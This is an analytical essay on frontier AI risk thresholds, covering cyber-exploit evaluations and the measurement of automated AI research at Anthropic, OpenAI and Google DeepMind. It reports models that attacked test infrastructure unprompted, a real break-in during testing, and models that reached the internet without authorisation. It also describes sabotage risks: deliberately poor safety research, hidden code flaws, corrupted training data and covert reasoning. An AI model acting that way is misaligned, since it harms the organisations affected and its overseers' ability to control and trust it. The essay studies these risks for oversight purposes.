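In these tests, the evaluator also supplies the intent by telling the model to attack. In the real world, someone has to want the attack, or the model has to start it without being asked. OpenAI now tests for the second possibility. It gave models extremely difficult exploit tasks, along with a chance to attack the surrounding test infrastructure instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the more capable model, tried in none. Rating the two models on capability alone would therefore have given the wrong order of risk from unauthorised attacks.

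The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest test of whether laboratory ability carries over to real systems. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of software exploits. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical, its highest threshold, so a model below that threshold could compromise a real organisation. The agents in AISI's accident in July also acted against real targets. "Hardened" describes the best-defended systems, and many organisations are easier to attack.

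These incidents happened during tests, some with the usual filters switched off, so they don't measure how often criminals succeed with the public versions. OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

Better tests could close part of this gap. The Decoder reported in May that AISI was building ranges with active defences. Evaluators could also install ordinary detection software in their existing ranges and record when a security team would have noticed the attack. A model that completes all 32 steps but sets off an alarm at step four is still dangerous to organisations without security monitoring, and other organisations would learn from the result how much time they have to respond.

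## Rating the automation of AI research

OpenAI could watch Astra break into a browser without harming the browser's users. Nobody can run a similar test for AI that speeds up AI research, because the full demonstration is a jump in the pace of progress at a working laboratory. By the time a developer measures the jump, it already has the resulting models. Three months at the fivefold pace in OpenAI's lagging indicator, for example, would produce 15 months of ordinary progress.

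Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* gives three reasons to worry about the pace of AI progress: sudden shifts of power between countries, AI systems with dangerous goals doing the research, and many other AI risks arriving sooner. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* adds that progress might speed up just as dangerous new abilities emerge and established alignment techniques stop working. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* points out that a developer can now rule out extremely rapid progress at a rival by estimating the rival's computing power. That check fails if better software alone can produce rapid progress.

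### What the thresholds require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each describe the danger both by what a model can do and by how fast AI is improving.

| Developer and version | Ability | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further |
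| OpenAI, April 2025 (Critical) | An AI agent does research better than any human | A generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Using a model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

OpenAI also has a lower threshold, called High. A model reaches it if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024.

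If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace, as in Anthropic's threshold, would mean 81-fold growth in a year. If computing power still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Forethought proposes a threshold at about the same level, software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023, and thinks reaching it would probably require AI that can automate more than 75% of AI research tasks.

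Anthropic regards the doubling as a possible early warning. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's critical reading of the company's August 2026 report, quotes the scenario that concerns Anthropic most, in which effective compute grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. At the ordinary rate of ninefold a year, a thousandfold gain takes just over three years. A developer that has confirmed two years of progress in one is already close to the bottom of that range, so the warning would come late.

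### Why Anthropic revised its threshold twice

In February 2026 Anthropic described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers noticed this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of capabilities progress.

The difference mattered because the median estimate among staff surveyed for the February report was that Claude Opus 4.6 raised productivity by 100%. On the productivity reading, Anthropic might already have reached the threshold. Anthropic had a sound reason for rejecting that reading. Doubling research work doesn't necessarily double progress, because people who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for their experiments to run.

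Under the July revision, AI would not meet the threshold if it only offset a slowdown in research. Suppose new ideas became harder to find, so that progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI restored the old pace. AI would be doubling the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the slowdown might keep cancelling the speed-up. It wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing rate, and admits that this has been difficult to define in measurable terms.

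This is a reasonable definition of runaway progress but a poor early warning. In the example, the laboratory already depends on AI for half its progress. If the slowdown came from a shortage of computing power, a large delivery of chips could end it, and the pace would jump without any earlier sign in the trend.

The revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the August report's cutoff date for Anthropic's models. It does not seem to have changed that report's verdict, because Anthropic also believed that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but it could change the verdict of a later report.

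### How Anthropic judged Opus 4.6

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on hard software problems and on two private sets of AI research tasks. The model solved about 21 of the 45 software problems. On one research set, it scored at or near the maximum on most tasks. On the other, it scored 0.613. If it had scored below 0.6, Anthropic would have ruled out that it matched an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic could therefore no longer use the research tasks to clear the model, and it based its verdict mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6, with better supporting software, was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none thought so. They said the model could not manage a loosely defined, week-long task by itself and lacked "taste", roughly the judgement to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Anthropic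 rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

METR agreed with the rating but found the evidence for it inadequate. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, lists several faults:

- The lowest answer that staff could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.
- Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had been judging a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic had counted that person as a no.
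- The survey's title and wording may have nudged staff towards low answers. One table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.
- METR's own trials with programmers have made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work.
- Ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic speed-up. AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans only set the direction.

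The survey's most serious fault is its answer options. All 16 people could have put the chance at 40% and still chosen the lowest answer. In the worked example, safeguards became worthwhile at 17%, but the survey could not show whether the staff put the chance above or below that figure. METR recommended letting people give any percentage, surveying more people and using neutral wording.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. It was reassured by two things, its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research. Anthropic had neither when it made its decision, and public use cannot provide this reassurance about a model that stays inside the company. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model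 2"* (2026), Anthropic now has such a model.

### The verdict in August and after

By August Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from very low to low. Webull reported that the company still placed its models below the threshold, but with less confidence. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its main products and systems, and The Next Web notes that the company's clearest tests no longer showed gains in capability.

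Anthropic did have one newer test, CoBench, on which models could still score higher. It measures how often a model can find the root cause of research problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mowshowitz agrees that the models can't do that yet, but notes that many engineers now think the models could replace junior employees within several months. In February, none of the 16 gave that answer after Anthropic followed up.

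In September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". METR (2026) was more guarded about the next model, Mythos 5.2. It said it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. That wording is more useful than just "below the threshold" because it includes METR's uncertainty as well as its conclusion.

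### Writing the safety report without waiting for the rating

Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold at the ability to do an entry-level researcher's work. Once a model crossed it, the policy required Anthropic to identify the main ways the model might pursue harmful goals of its own and explain what the company had done about them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a practice version of this analysis in October 2025, before any model had crossed the threshold. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6, though it maintained that the model was below the threshold.

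These reports examine how a model could undermine its own developer, for example by deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models. In 2025 Anthropic found that the risk was very low. In April 2026 it still called the risk from Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for earlier models. By August it had raised its estimate from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

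Separating the report from the rating was a good decision. It is much easier to tell that a model is clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 than to tell whether it could replace a researcher. Writing a report also places no burden on users, so by the cut-off formula it is worth doing even when the chance of danger is small. The report also gives outsiders an argument to check. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found the evidence on Opus 4.6 generally clear, though it called for more analysis in places.

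But the separation is only partial, because Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 still relied partly on a judgement about narrower capabilities, that the model had limited ability to reason covertly and to complete long software tasks. In August Anthropic conceded that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert abilities. The case also depends on monitoring. Mowshowitz objects that models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after the incidents at OpenAI.

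A report does not itself provide protection. Anthropic still ties its most demanding plans, including defences against the world's best-resourced attackers and complete logs of critical AI development, to the research threshold. Sabotage is also only one of the dangers, since a model that faithfully did what its developer wanted could still make progress too fast for governments and other companies to respond.

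### Which precursor could serve as an alert

Anthropic writes in its policy that it may make sense to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards attached. Four measurements could each be the basis for such a threshold.

| Precursor | Recent result | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks | About 12 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every four months | Clear, self-contained tasks are easier than open-ended research |
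| Efficiency in choosing experiments | Anthropic's staff found in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 lacked taste | Short test problems may not represent a laboratory's research |
| Diagnosing past research problems | 62.8% for Model 2, against a mark of 85% | Somebody has already found these problems and solved them |
| Speed-up inside a laboratory | Significant at Anthropic, but less than double | Staff may misjudge it, and extra chips or people can look like an effect of AI |

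Task length is the measure with the longest record. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of an hour and a half a year later. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers METR's version of this trend flawed but still the best single piece of evidence for predicting when AI will automate coding. Coding is only part of research, however. Anthropic's staff found that Opus 4.6 could not manage a vague week-long task, even though it could complete 12-hour tasks.

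Developers who rely on the trend may also get too little warning. At one doubling every four months, models would have gone from 12-hour tasks in February 2026 to 40-hour tasks in September. In April, Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks are too few to establish a new trend, but the result shows that developers shouldn't use the earlier trend to time their safeguards.

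Choosing experiments is closer to the bottleneck, since taste was one of the things staff found missing in Opus 4.6. A developer could test this skill by giving a model and human experts the same open-ended research problems, then comparing how much computing power their experiments use to reach equally good answers.

An alert level set at the point where a model matches experts on a test could give useful warning, because a developer can run the test before using the model in its own research. Matching the experts still wouldn't show that research had sped up. A laboratory may need months to find out whether an idea was good, and the experts who take the test may be weaker than its best researchers.

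CoBench uses a laboratory's real problems, which makes it a good second check, but its scores need careful interpretation. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. This should have put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage, yet it still beat Mythos 5. Either the newer model is worse at this work or the test is too noisy to detect modest differences. In both cases, a developer should not be reassured when a model scores below its predecessor.

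The speed-up inside a laboratory is the most direct measurement. A developer could make it less subjective with a small experiment that randomly assigns research tasks to staff using either the newest model or an older one, then compares how long the tasks take. Tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending, as METR suggests, would help to show whether faster work led to faster progress.

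The best arrangement would use experiment choice to trigger the alert and the measured speed-up to decide how far to escalate. The developer could monitor its internal AI use more closely once models match experts at choosing experiments, and add stronger security once research moves 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI (an illustrative figure). In July, Anthropic set aside this comparison with research done without AI. The comparison is unsuitable for identifying runaway progress, but it would show a laboratory's growing dependence on AI even while the overall trend stayed flat. A developer that compared each model only with the previous one would have to multiply the results, because four successive gains of 20% roughly double the speed.
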